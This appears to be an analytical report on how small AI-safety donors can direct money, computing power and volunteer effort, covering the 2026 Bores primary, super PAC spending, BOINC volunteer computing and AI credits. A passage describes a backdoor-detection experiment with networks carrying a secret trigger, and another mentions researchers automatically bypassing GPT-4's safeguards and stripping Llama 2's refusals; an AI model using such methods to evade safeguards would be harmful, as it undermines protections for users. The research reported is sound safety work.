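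Money also stops helping at some point, as Gideon's unspent millions in hard money show. In 2022, a super PAC funded mainly by FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a pandemic-preparedness researcher running in a Democratic primary in Oregon. Flynn lost badly. That was outside money, and some voters disliked its source, so his loss is weak evidence about a campaign with thousands of its own small donors. It does suggest checking whether a candidate appeals to voters before asking whether they are short of money.

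### What political gifts cost the donor

The first objection to giving to a 501(c)(4) is that the gift isn't tax-deductible. Someone with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to charity saves about $341,000 in federal tax, so a 501(c)(4) would have to do about 50% more good per dollar to be the better choice. The deduction hardly matters to small donors. Most Americans don't itemise their deductions, and from 2026 those who don't can deduct only their first $1,000 of cash gifts. A single non-itemiser in the 22% bracket would save $220 on the first $1,000 given to charity and nothing on anything more.

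Donors whose employers match gifts lose more by giving to politics, since companies normally match only gifts to charities. An Anthropic employee whose gifts of shares are matched three to one would give up $3 in matching funds for every $1 moved from charity to politics.

Political gifts can also affect a donor's later career. Anyone can search the FEC's records by name and find a gift's date, its recipient and the donor's employer. A researcher who later applies for a post in an administration of the other party, or at an organisation that has to look neutral, may have to explain a gift made years earlier. This is a particular problem in AI policy, where many of the people most willing to give also hope to work in government. An ordinary gift to a 501(c)(4) avoids the problem because the group usually keeps its donors' names private. Disclosure can also hurt candidates if opponents use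 a list of donors to portray them as the choice of an outside movement.

A third worry is that the issue will become partisan. If donors concerned about AI give mostly to one party, members of the other may come to see AI safety as their opponents' cause, making it harder to pass laws that need votes from both sides. One donor who publicly explained a switch to political giving noted that the recipients had mostly been Democrats so far, although party was not the aim. Donors could agree to support candidates from both parties, but each gives separately and usually to a party they already like. A PAC could balance its own gifts, but they would again be subject to the $5,000 limit.

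Some people who accept the need for political work doubt that tax category is the right criterion. Large funders also avoid several 501(c)(3) groups that campaign publicly on AI, including PauseAI's US branch, which leaves them short of money. Lobbying happens largely out of sight, so small donors have trouble telling which 501(c)(4) does it well.

### Britain, France and Germany

Britain has traditionally limited what campaigns spend rather than the size of gifts. In the 2024 general election, a candidate in a rural seat with 75,000 voters could spend about £20,400 in the final weeks, so 204 people giving £100 each would have provided all the money the campaign could legally spend in that period. Other people could spend only £700 for or against a particular candidate without the candidate's permission, and a group working to a common plan shared one £700 limit. Gifts of more than £500 to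 a party must come from a permitted source, such as someone on the UK electoral register.

The European Union lets its members regulate the funding of national elections, and their rules differ widely. France bars companies from giving and lets a person give at most €4,600 to all the candidates in an election combined, so a donor who supports two candidates has to split that amount between them. Germany sets no limit on gifts to parties, so one rich supporter can give as much as any number of small donors, but it requires quick publication of the largest gifts.

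## How well did small AI safety donors spread their money in the 2026 elections?

On 20 October 2025 Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, announced that he was running for Congress. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law that requires large AI developers to disclose their safety protocols. The same day Eric Neyman, who had written about political giving for several years, told readers worried about AI that donating to Bores was among the best giving opportunities he had ever come across, and that donations would do the most good if made that day.

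Bores wanted to succeed Jerry Nadler, who was retiring from New York's 12th district in Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the party's primary, on 23 June 2026, would effectively decide who won the seat.

### What $3,500 was expected to buy

Neyman gave Bores a 20% chance of winning. He guessed that the campaign could win one more vote for every $300 it spent on advertising, so a gift of $3,500, the limit for the primary, would bring about 12 votes. He put the chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes at 1.6%, so each extra vote would raise the chance of winning by about 0.0016 percentage points. Gifts totaling $85,000 would bring about 283 votes and raise the chance by 0.45 points.

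Early gifts counted for more because they also signalled strength. Campaigns often announce what they raised on the first day, and a large figure helps them win endorsements. Erik Bottcher, one of Bores's rivals, had set a state record with $683,000. Neyman valued a first-day dollar at 2.5 times a dollar given in 2026, which made $85,000 worth about 1.1 points. He subtracted a tenth because a strong start might provoke the AI industry to spend more against Bores, leaving about one point. On these figures, 24 people giving $3,500 each on the first day would do as much as 61 people giving that much in 2026.

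By April, in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, Neyman thought Bores more likely to win but expected much less from each gift:

| | First day, October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bores's chance of winning | 20% | 30% |
| Votes won by $3,500 | about 12 | about 5 |
| Gain in the chance of winning from $3,500 | about 0.04 points | a little over 0.01 points |
| Cost of one point | about $85,000 | roughly $350,000 |

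A gift in April no longer signalled strength, so it lost the multiplier of 2.5. Bores had raised somewhat more than Neyman expected and outside groups had spent far more, so each extra dollar did less. Neyman also now thought campaign spending in general was slightly less effective, and together these changes cut the value of a gift by another factor of about 2.5. But the race had stayed close, which made a margin of under 1,000 votes about 1.5 times as likely. Multiplying $85,000 by 2.5 twice and dividing by 1.5 gives about $354,000.

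His advice on how much to give also changed. The law let each person give Bores $7,000, but he could spend $3,500 of that only in the general election and would have to return it if he lost the primary. In October this second $3,500 was a bargain, because it added to the totals that impressed endorsers and the donor had an 80% chance of getting it back. After the fundraising quarter closed on 31 March, no other quarterly report was due before the primary, so the second $3,500 could no longer impress many people, and it could not buy advertising for the primary.

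People could also give time. Neyman guessed that phoning strangers or knocking on doors would win one vote for every 5 to 10 hours of work. At $700 a vote, an hour of that work was worth the same as a donation of $70 to $140. Volunteers might need only an hour per vote if they talked to voters they already knew, and the campaign used an app that compared volunteers' phone contacts with its list of registered voters.

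### Did too much money go to one primary?

Two networks of super PACs fought over the race. Leading the Future wants light regulation of AI and one national set of rules that overrides state laws. Its main donors are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Leading the Future named Bores its top target in November 2025. Former members of Congress from both parties set up Public First to counter it. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has received large donations from Anthropic.

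Bores lost by about 39% to 35% to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $21.3 million of AI spending on Bores, while Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, counted $19 million for him and $8 million against. The main difference is that Sledge counted only the two networks. Figures from Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms*, The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026) and Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* fill in the rest:

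| Group | Money for or against Bores |
|---|---|
| Public First | about $15 million for |
| Leading the Future | more than $8.1 million against |
| A committee with one cryptocurrency billionaire behind it | up to $3.5 million for |
| Dream NYC, a super PAC formed to support him | $0.58 million for, by 4 June |
| Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by tech workers | $0.25 million for |

These come to about $27.4 million. The first two total $23.1 million, slightly more than Sledge's figure, probably because the tallies treat some payments differently. Other interests also spent heavily. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg put $10 million behind Lasher, and Hell Gate's *Here Comes the Super PAC Tsunami* reported that Nuestro PAC, which mobilises Latino voters, had spent nearly $2 million against him.

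Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on all primaries, so 42% of that went to the Bores primary. Public First concentrated its money more than Leading the Future did. Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks tech money in politics, put its total spending by July at $20.8 million, so about 70% had gone to the Bores race. Public First's three super PACs had about $2.1 million left at the end of June, four months before the general election, although the nonprofit behind them could send more. Leading the Future still had $31.5 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

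Much of the money also came late. On 4 June, Transformer's tracker showed $3 million in spending by Public First's Democratic arm and $4.2 million by Leading the Future's. If those figures were complete, Public First spent about four fifths of its $15 million in the last three weeks. Someone who gave in April because of Neyman's estimate of five votes could not have known that, and their gift probably won fewer than five.

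Concentrating on one race can still be right, because extra votes matter only where the margin is small. In October, Neyman rated Bores two to three times as good as the next-best political gift then available. By April the cost of a point had risen fourfold, but he still thought Bores was the best choice. He had raised his estimate of what a win would achieve, expecting it to reassure other politicians who feared Leading the Future and to make Bores a leading voice on AI among House Democrats. Without that higher estimate, the alternative might well have become the better gift.

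### Gifts from AI company staff

AI company staff who gave directly to campaigns spread their money more widely. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* analysed federal filings to the end of March 2026 and found 302 gifts worth more than $880,000 from Anthropic employees and 162 worth more than $300,000 from OpenAI employees. Bores received $186,000 from Anthropic employees, about a fifth of their total.

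The legal limit on contributions probably explains much of the spreading. Anthropic's donors gave more than $12,500 each on average, but none could give more than $7,000 to Bores's campaign. A donor who wanted to give the rest directly to candidates had to choose at least one besides Bores.

Scott Wiener, a California state senator running for Congress, was Neyman's second choice and received more than $110,000 from Anthropic's staff. Wiener had led the effort to pass SB 53, California's AI transparency law. The top two candidates in California's primary advance to the November election regardless of party, so Neyman recommended giving Wiener the full $7,000.

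None of these gifts could decide a race, but few were small by ordinary standards. Anthropic's staff gave Bores 56 gifts averaging about $3,300, close to the limit for one election. Three employees gave nearly a third of everything Anthropic's staff gave. Filings usually leave out people who gave a campaign $200 or less, so the smallest gifts are missing. Neyman's advice may also have discouraged small gifts. He thought a gift of around $250 wasn't worth the career risk for most AI safety researchers who hadn't recently given to Democrats.

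Bores had raised $2.2 million by the start of 2026, more than any rival. According to City & State's *Only 12% of Alex Bores’ donations come from NY-12* (2026), almost half came from California and 17% from Berkeley alone, slightly more than from all of Manhattan. Lasher had raised 68% of his money in Manhattan, and his campaign manager joked that the campaign would "get crushed in those Berkeley election districts". Donors who coordinate across the country can fund a local race quickly, but rivals can point out how few of them live there.

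### How much of the rest was small?

In October, Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reported that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the 2026 elections. That total mixes researchers' personal gifts with money from large organisations. The parts with known donors look like this:

| Money | Amount | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct gifts by Anthropic and OpenAI staff, to March | about $1.2 million | Individual employees |
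| Dream NYC, to March | $402,510 | Three people gave all but $10 |
| Public First's main super PAC, April to June | $3.4 million | More than $2 million from staff of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI; Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million |
| Public First's nonprofit to its Democratic super PAC, April to June | nearly $10 million | Need not disclose its donors |
| Guardrails Alliance, to October | $11.7 million | Tech workers, unions and parents, in unknown shares |

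Direct gifts up to March equal only 2.5% of the $48 million, though staff gave more later. Transformer names Daniel Ziegler, an Anthropic employee, as Dream NYC's largest donor, with $290,000. It would have taken 83 people to give Bores that much directly for the primary.

Public First's nonprofit, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4), so it can keep its donors' names private. Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who runs the network, told Newsday that it had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations before Anthropic gave $20 million. Sledge reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be spent on elections. But if a group has other money, a gift reserved for lobbying can free that money for elections. This displacement within one organisation makes the stipulation less restrictive than it sounds.

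Guardrails Alliance came closest to a pooled fund for small donors. Two Democratic organisers launched it on 18 June with about $5 million and hoped to raise $15 million. It first spent $250,000 supporting Bores, days before the vote, which added just over 1% to what the safety groups spent for him. Shaunna Thomas, one of the founders, said the aim was to give people who feared the industry's influence a political home, and was never to match Leading the Future's spending.

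### How donors found out where to give

Neyman made his case for Bores publicly and asked readers to donate through his own link instead of the campaign's website, so that Bores would know the money came from people who cared about AI safety. The campaign could see how much this group gave through the link, but donors had to wait for the campaign's announcements and quarterly reports to learn how much the others had given.

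He kept most of his other recommendations private because he considered them politically sensitive. Readers could ask for them through an online form, but he said only that he might reply. Similar forms recruited volunteers to talk to voters they knew, and organisers for those volunteers. Unlike a public list, an adviser who answers donors one at a time can send each of them to a race that still needs money, much as the organiser of a registry decides whom to call. But when the advice is private, nobody else can compare the recommendations with the results or check whether the adviser spread the money well.

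### The November results

Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress. Stan puts AI super PAC spending over the whole cycle at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, so about a third of it went to the Manhattan primary.

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. Most of the Republicans that either network backed in the closest races also lost. Sledge calculated shortly before the vote that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent.

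The networks' records in the primaries had looked much better. CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed won, one lost and two had yet to face voters. Public First Action had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores lost. But donors learn little from a win rate if the winners were never in danger of losing. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* gives the example of two Texas Republicans, Chris Gober and Jessica Steinmann, on whom Leading the Future's Republican arm spent nearly $1.3 million. Both won more than half the vote in crowded primaries, enough to avoid a run-off.

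In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) makes the same comparison for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that Leading the Future modelled itself on. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive races. Only the competitive races help donors judge whether a group chooses well.

### Did the money change anything?

Bores's defeat doesn't show that Neyman was wrong, because a candidate with a 30% chance loses 70% of the time, and no single election can test whether a gift was worth five votes or twelve. Bores lost by a few thousand votes, outside the 1,000-vote window in Neyman's calculation, so a few more donors would not have changed the result. If the margin was 3,000 votes and each $3,500 gift was worth five, the campaign would have needed 600 more people to give the maximum, or $2.1 million, and more if returns kept diminishing.

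The effect of the attacks is harder to judge. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports regulation, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash carried him close to winning. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* also reported that Leading the Future did not celebrate his loss. Neyman agreed that the attacks had helped Bores, through news coverage. But over the same months Bores spent his own money and his allies spent millions on him. The attacks brought in some of those allies, so nobody can separate the effect of the advertisements from that of the money raised to answer them.

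Both sides wanted more than the seat itself. Neyman thought Leading the Future attacked Bores to frighten other politicians, and his contacts in Washington told him it was working. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that both networks were partly sending signals to other politicians. The effect of such signals depends on how politicians interpret the result. Groups backing Bores spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future spent against him, so politicians who heard that he was outspent and beaten may have drawn the wrong conclusion.

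Lasher's victory also changes what the gifts were worth. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and after winning he promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores. The benefit of electing Bores was therefore the difference between him and Lasher, which is smaller than the difference between him and an average member of Congress. The strongest reason to prefer Bores was that Neyman expected him to be an unusually active leader on AI. But donors who cared mainly about how the seat's holder would vote on AI had less at stake than one might infer from the $27 million.

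Safety donors may have had more influence on the AI industry's spending. Curi reports that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because of a revolt among OpenAI's staff. Some donors had given because they feared the industry's money would silence candidates. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and gave to both parties, said he didn't want a repeat of 2024, when crypto money shaped most candidates' positions. The public's dislike of data centres probably did more to make the industry cautious than these donors did.

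### Objections to the spending

Kovacevich thinks AI groups got very little for their money, partly because few people choose candidates based on AI. In polling by Blue Rose Research, AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. Leading the Future argues that any AI law will need 60 votes in the Senate, so people serious about safety should build a broad coalition.

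Some Democrats have objected for a different reason, telling Guardrails Alliance that opposing sitting Democrats could help elect Republicans who are less inclined to regulate AI. Thomas replied that Republican leaders disagreed with most Americans on AI and that Democrats should take up the issue boldly. On election night, Lasher told both AI camps that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you". Spending also differed by party. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, found that AI-sceptic groups had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats, while groups that favour faster development had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats.

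Campaign-finance watchdogs object to both camps. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from a few AI companies, executives and investors, including Anthropic, and argues that such sums drown out ordinary voters. The group wants better disclosure, stricter rules to keep outside spending independent of campaigns and, eventually, an end to unlimited spending. White told public radio that the fight mirrored the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic (WYSU, 2026). Carson disagrees and describes the fight as a contest between two philosophical movements that both have rich supporters.

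Transformer, a publication close to the safety donors and funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, argues in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* that groups like Public First should say where their money comes from. It also reports that a government accountability group saw signs of possibly illegal coordination in Dream NYC's close ties to Bores's campaign.

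## Can donated computing power be matched to AI safety research?

Unlike money, unused computing time can't be saved for later. AI safety supporters can donate computing power in three ways. They can lend their own computers when they aren't using them, give credits (prepaid rights to rent a company's computers or use its AI models), or help pay for a cluster, a group of linked machines that many researchers share. Home computers often have no suitable work to do, credits expire before anyone claims them, and clusters turn applicants away.

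### How volunteer computing works

Most volunteer projects use BOINC, free software that a team at the University of California, Berkeley, began developing in 2002. Its designer, Anderson (2019), in *BOINC*, counted about 700,000 active devices and 30 projects. A volunteer installs the program and chooses projects, and the program then works in the background:

1. Researchers cut a large calculation into work units that a home computer can finish alone, ideally in about an hour.
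2. The project's server sends copies of each unit to two computers with different owners and sets a deadline. *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (2013) describes a project that typically allows two weeks.
3. The computers run the unit and return their results.
4. If the results match, the server accepts them. If they don't, it sends the unit to a third computer.
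5. If a result misses the deadline, the server sends a new copy to someone else.

The server checks results because faulty hardware produces wrong answers and some volunteers cheat. Running every unit twice halves the available computing power, so BOINC can also track each computer's results. Once a computer has produced enough matching results in a row, the server rechecks only a few of its units.

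Volunteers traditionally picked their own projects, so they face the same problem as the 600 supporters who can't see one another's choices. Anderson describes a newer arrangement in which volunteers choose a field, such as cancer research, and a coordinator assigns their computers to projects. This works like a pooled fund for computing time.

### More volunteers than work

Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move, started 2020 with about 30,000 devices. After it announced simulations of the new coronavirus, more than 400,000 devices joined within two weeks, according to Folding@home's *2020 in review, and happy new year 2021!*. *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021) reports that the total passed one million in under three months.

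The project could not use all the donated computers at first. Greg Bowman, who led it, told IPS News that the servers easily handled three to five times the usual traffic. At twenty times, they could not save results fast enough, and the project stopped sending out work. In a forum thread titled *out of work?????*, volunteers complained that their computers had been idle for 24 to 48 hours. One of them pointed out that researchers also had to create new work units. Hackaday's *Behind the scenes of Folding@Home* (2020) adds that the project needed experts to interpret the results. For a while, more home computers therefore did not help, because the project was limited by both its equipment and its staff.

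Money and equipment raised the cap. According to the US National Science Foundation (NSF) article *Leading an army of citizen scientists in the fight against COVID-19*, a rapid NSF grant paid for new servers, and technology companies also helped. At its peak, Folding@home had about 280,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also do most AI computing, and by a conservative estimate was five times as fast as the best supercomputer of the time. It simulated a tenth of a second of the virus's proteins in motion and found more than 50 hidden pockets that drugs might target. During the server shortage, $100 towards a server would probably have achieved more than another volunteer.

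### Of 8,000 donated hours, 3,600 are useful

Suppose 1,000 volunteers each lend a computer for eight hours a day, for a total of 8,000 computer-hours. Each work unit takes an hour, the server requires matching results from two computers, and 10% of results never come back. The server receives 7,200 results a day, enough to complete 3,600 units. The other 4,400 hours are used for checking or lost with the missing results.

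| How the server checks results | Useful hours a day |
|---|---|
| Runs every unit on two computers | 3,600 |
| Runs one unit in ten on a second computer | about 6,500 |
| Tests each result itself, at little cost | 7,200 |

Lost results also cause delays. With a two-week deadline, 19% of units lack at least one result when the deadline passes, and 2% lack one after a second deadline. A researcher who needs all 10,000 units would still be waiting for about 200 after four weeks.

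To compare this with renting, suppose each computer uses an extra 300 watts while working and electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. A donated hour then costs the volunteer 6 cents, and a useful hour costs 13 cents. Anderson estimated that a typical project also spends about $100,000 a year on servers and a part-time administrator. Spread over 1.3 million useful hours a year, that adds nearly 8 cents, bringing the total to about 21 cents per useful hour. With only 100 volunteers, the project's own costs would be about 76 cents per useful hour unless it could be run more cheaply, so a volunteer project also needs a minimum number of volunteers to be worthwhile.

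Each volunteer in this example spends about $175 a year on electricity and provides about 1,300 useful hours of computing. If a similar machine rents for 50 cents an hour, $175 would buy only 350 hours, so lending the computer is much better. At 10 cents an hour, it would buy 1,750 hours, so the volunteer would do better to switch the computer off and donate the money.

Some computing is already very cheap. Tom's Hardware's *Firm that lets you rent out your idle Mac for AI inference* reports that owners' earnings on one network had fallen to $1.23 a day, or about 5 cents an hour for a Mac running around the clock. This isn't the price of renting the computer in the example, because customers pay more than owners receive and a Mac uses less electricity than a gaming PC. An owner could rent out the Mac and donate the earnings, about $450 a year before electricity. Any AI safety group could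 use that money, including the great majority that have no work for a stranger's Mac.

Anderson calculated that a volunteer computing project costing $100,000 a year would have to pay Amazon $42 million for the same computing power. His comparison leaves out the volunteers' electricity and assumes a rented machine about sixty times slower than the peak speed he gave for new home computers. Someone renting GPUs today would pay far less.

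Cash also helps more than donated computing power when a project is short of servers or staff, or when the research needs hardware that people don't have at home.

### Which safety research fits home computers

Scattered computers suit work made up of many independent runs. The clearest safety-related example is MLC@Home, which John Clemens, a doctoral student in Maryland, launched on BOINC in 2020. He wanted to know whether someone could find a backdoor in a neural network by examining its weights (the numbers it learns in training) without running it.

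Clemens (2021), in *MLDS*, reports that 2,200 volunteers had trained more than 750,000 small networks. One set of networks imitated five simple machines, and another imitated the same machines but had a secret trigger, a sequence of three commands that reversed the next three outputs. Clemens then trained programs to use a network's weights to identify which set it belonged to. The best program for each machine was right at least 99% of the time for three machines, 71% for a fourth and 55% for the fifth. Guessing would have scored 50%.

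That is encouraging but far from a test for today's AI models. The networks had 4,364 weights each, while large models have billions, and the detectors learned from 800 labelled examples of each kind. Nobody has 800 copies of a frontier model with a known backdoor. The work did suit volunteers well, because each computer could train a network alone and the server could test it quickly, which is the least demanding kind of checking in the table.

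MLC@Home still had volunteers when it completed its planned datasets and stopped in October 2022, with no further experiments to run. According to BOINC Projects' *MLC@Home*, Clemens had found it hard to attract researchers with new experiments, and some of the networks planned for a later dataset could be trained quickly enough without volunteers. In August 2025 MLC@Home said there had been no interest in continuing and closed the volunteer project permanently.

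Testing small open models, which anyone can download and run, would also suit donated computers. To ask 200 models 10,000 questions each, a researcher could have each computer download one model and run a batch of the questions on it. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at half a byte each, needs about 4 gigabytes of memory, which many gaming PCs have, but one with 400 billion weights needs about 200 gigabytes, which almost none have.

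Lawton (2025), in *Enabling Distributed LLM Computing*, proposed that BOINC's developers build a system for this kind of work, including tests of whether models behave as intended. The thread has no replies. Checking results would be harder than for MLC@Home, because two computers can round numbers differently and give different answers to the same question. BOINC can reduce this problem by sending both copies of a task to computers of the same type. Researchers would also have to keep some tests, such as those that ask a model for dangerous instructions, off strangers' computers.

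### Training across distant machines

Training one large model on many computers is much harder, because they have to keep exchanging updates to the model's weights. If each computer sends updates for 8 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, it must send 16 gigabytes after every training step. The Center for AI Safety's cluster, whose machines are linked at 1,600 gigabits per second, could send that in less than a tenth of a second. A home connection that uploads 100 megabits per second would need 21 minutes, or 148 days over 10,000 steps.

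Researchers reduce this waiting by letting each machine train alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges. Exchanging every 500 steps cuts the waiting from 148 days to about seven hours. But the machines' model weights diverge between exchanges, and each machine still needs enough memory for its share of the model.

In 2025 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, with help from GPUs around the world. The distant GPUs mostly generated the model's answers to practice problems, while a central group of machines used the answers to update the model. Generating answers is again a set of independent runs, so the limit has moved mainly for the parts of training that people can split up this way.

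Home volunteers have shown much less. BOINC Projects' *Axiom Distributed AI* describes an unconventional attempt to train a neural network on volunteers' computers. The project ran from January to March 2026, had 65 active users one week before it ended, and produced no listed scientific publications. AI safety researchers who want to train or examine large models still need a computing cluster.

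### Who gets time on a shared cluster

The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, gives safety researchers free use of 256 GPUs and a support team. Running nonstop, the GPUs would provide about 6,100 GPU-hours a day on fast, well-connected machines. Researchers have used the cluster to bypass GPT-4's safeguards automatically. Another team on the cluster's publication list removed most refusals from Meta's Llama 2 model for a few hundred dollars, so useful safety research can require only modest computing power.

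The main difficulty is getting access to the cluster. An earlier version of the centre's form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, said that the cluster was mainly for professors and closed to new applicants. Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* says that the only outsiders who can now apply are researchers with AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. The centre relies on Schmidt Sciences to judge the research, which saves staff time but excludes anyone the funder overlooked.

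Public programmes accept a wider range of people. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a US government scheme, combines computing from public laboratories and companies, including $20 million in credits from Microsoft. According to Granted's *AI Compute Grants in 2026*, researchers at US universities and nonprofits can apply, and graduate students need a letter from a supervisor. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded US project, keeps large open models running and lets researchers send in experiments on the models' inner workings, so dozens of people can study one copy.

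Most programmes also limit how much computing each project gets and for how long. *Kempner Institute announces 2026 Accelerator Awards request for proposals* describes awards to Harvard faculty of up to 64 GPUs for up to 30 days, or about 46,000 GPU hours. Griffin (2026), in *DOE Opens Free Supercomputer Access for AI Research Teams*, reports that a US Department of Energy centre offers up to 10,000 hours on machines with four GPUs each and reviews proposals until the computing runs out. End dates let programmes reassign unused time. Allocating computing first come, first served is simple, but good proposals that arrive after it runs out are turned away.

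One BOINC rule handles uneven demand better. Each research group has a balance that grows steadily up to a maximum and falls as the group uses computing time. The group with the largest balance goes next. A small group that needs the machines twice a year can get its results quickly, while a group that uses them every day gets whatever time is left.

Small donors can't add their own computers to these clusters, but they could pay for a larger one. *Just Compute* proposes a charity that would buy chips and give researchers time on them. *What research commons can learn from UBI* suggests spending AI safety money on shared computing, datasets and models. A cluster takes a lot of money to buy and loses value as its chips age, so a small pool of donors may do better to rent computing power.

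### Credits from AI companies

Companies that sell access to AI models can give it away cheaply and decide who receives it. In *OpenAI gives 100,000 scientists free AI, and shows how*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI is giving 100,000 researchers free access through 2027. According to Granted, Anthropic gives each of its AI safety fellows about $60,000 of computing. Researchers who already have this support would gain little from an outsider's spare credits.

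Other programmes serve people who write open-source software, some of whom build tools for safety research. OpenAI's *Codex open source fund* has $1 million and gives up to $25,000 in credits per project, enough for 40 projects at the maximum. *Free Claude Max for (large project) open source maintainers* (Willison, 2026) notes that in February Anthropic began offering up to 10,000 contributors six months of a $200-a-month plan. If all 10,000 took it up, the offer would be worth $12 million at list price.

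Metaculus, a forecasting site, matched credits to need more closely. In *OpenAI and Anthropic donate credits for AI forecasting*, it asked people building forecasting programs for a competition to describe their plans and estimate how much model use they would need. Such estimates let an organiser see total demand before handing out any credits.

Researchers who don't qualify have to ask around. In *Want to donate cloud credits for AI safety research?*, jakobov asked strangers on a forum for unused credits because the ones he had won at a hackathon were about to expire, and the first reply came from another team with the same problem.

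### Can individuals give away unused credits?

There is little evidence that donated computing power can be matched to AI safety research. Several 2026 schemes let people donate or pool model access, but none of those found for this report is for safety research.

The closest example comes from the AI company Imbue. Its *Use your unused Claude tokens for good* (2026) estimates that 40% of a typical day's allowance on Anthropic's Claude plans expires unused, because the allowance resets every five hours and doesn't carry over. Imbue's tool checks every ten minutes for spare allowance and starts a task if there is any. The company was working with a cancer researcher on a way to donate spare allowance to genetics research with one command.

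Other schemes start with money. Kellen's *Launching opub* describes a site that turns donations into model access for a chosen open-source project, with a spending limit and a public record of what the project spent. On FablePool's *Open pools*, people put credits towards a target for each software idea. Five funders had put 5,611 credits towards one idea's target of 20,000.

Recipients may prefer other support to AI credits. In the discussion *Donating AI credits to open source projects*, one developer would rather have a subscription, and said money would be "amazing". Unrequested work can be a burden. Wagner, in *I built a bot that donates my unused Cursor Composer tokens*, describes a program that uses his spare allowance to fix other people's software and submit the changes. Kellen reports that the people who run such projects are already struggling with a flood of AI-written contributions,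 and that some have stopped accepting any.

Companies with large unused balances can also sell them. *Who Are the Token Brokers?* (Lenhard, 2026) found brokers buying start-ups' credits to resell, and one message offered access to AI models at 40–50% below list price. A start-up that could sell its credits gives up that income by donating them.

### Calling on credits before they expire

A pledge-then-call registry could suit credits well, because the organiser could use their expiry dates to decide whom to call first. Members would list what they have, when it expires and what it can be used for. Researchers would describe their projects and estimate their needs, as Metaculus asked its contestants to do.

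Suppose a researcher needs $100 of model use a day for 12 days, and three members have pledged credits:

| Member | Credits | Expire in |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | $500 | 5 days |
| Bo | $800 | 20 days |
| Cy | $2,000 | 90 days |

If the organiser calls Ana first, her credits cover the first five days and Bo's cover the other seven. Cy still has $2,000 for the next project, and Bo has $100 left that he can use for another eight days. If the organiser calls Cy first because he has the most credits, Cy is left with $800, and Ana's and Bo's combined $1,300 may expire unused. Some members won't answer, so the organiser should ask early enough to call someone else.

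Members often can't give researchers access to their accounts. According to a hackathon team in ETHGlobal's *collab*, sharing an account or its access key breaks providers' terms and exposes the owner's credentials. A member could instead run the researcher's task on their own account and return the results, if the provider allows it. Safety tests need particular care because a provider might mistake an attempt to make a model misbehave for real misuse and suspend the account. It would be safer to get the provider's permission first, or to ask it to move the credits to the researcher.

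Because allowances reset every five hours, members have no time to contact a researcher when they have some left over. Researchers would have to prepare a queue of tasks in advance, and each member's computer would take the next task whenever the member had allowance to spare, as computers running BOINC do with work units. If preparing the tasks takes five hours and 50 members each give $10 of leftover allowance, the researcher gets $100 of model use for each hour of preparation. With ten members, the researcher gets $20 an hour and would probably do better to spend the five hours applying for a grant.

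## How can volunteer evaluators be sent where they are needed?

Volunteer evaluators are unpaid people who test AI models. Some write questions that models might not be able to answer. Others compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, or look for faults such as false claims and biased advice. Unlike donated computers, which often sit idle because researchers haven't prepared enough work for them, these volunteers tend to produce more than researchers have time to check.

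By late 2026 AI models do much of this work, including marking answers and discarding questions that are too easy. People still add their preferences and their knowledge of a language, a trade or a place. They also make different mistakes than models do, so they can catch some faults that automatic tests miss. AI companies evidently still value these contributions. Arena, a site where the public votes on models' answers, sells evaluations to AI developers, and *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that Arena's annual revenue has passed $100 million.

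### Someone has to read the submissions

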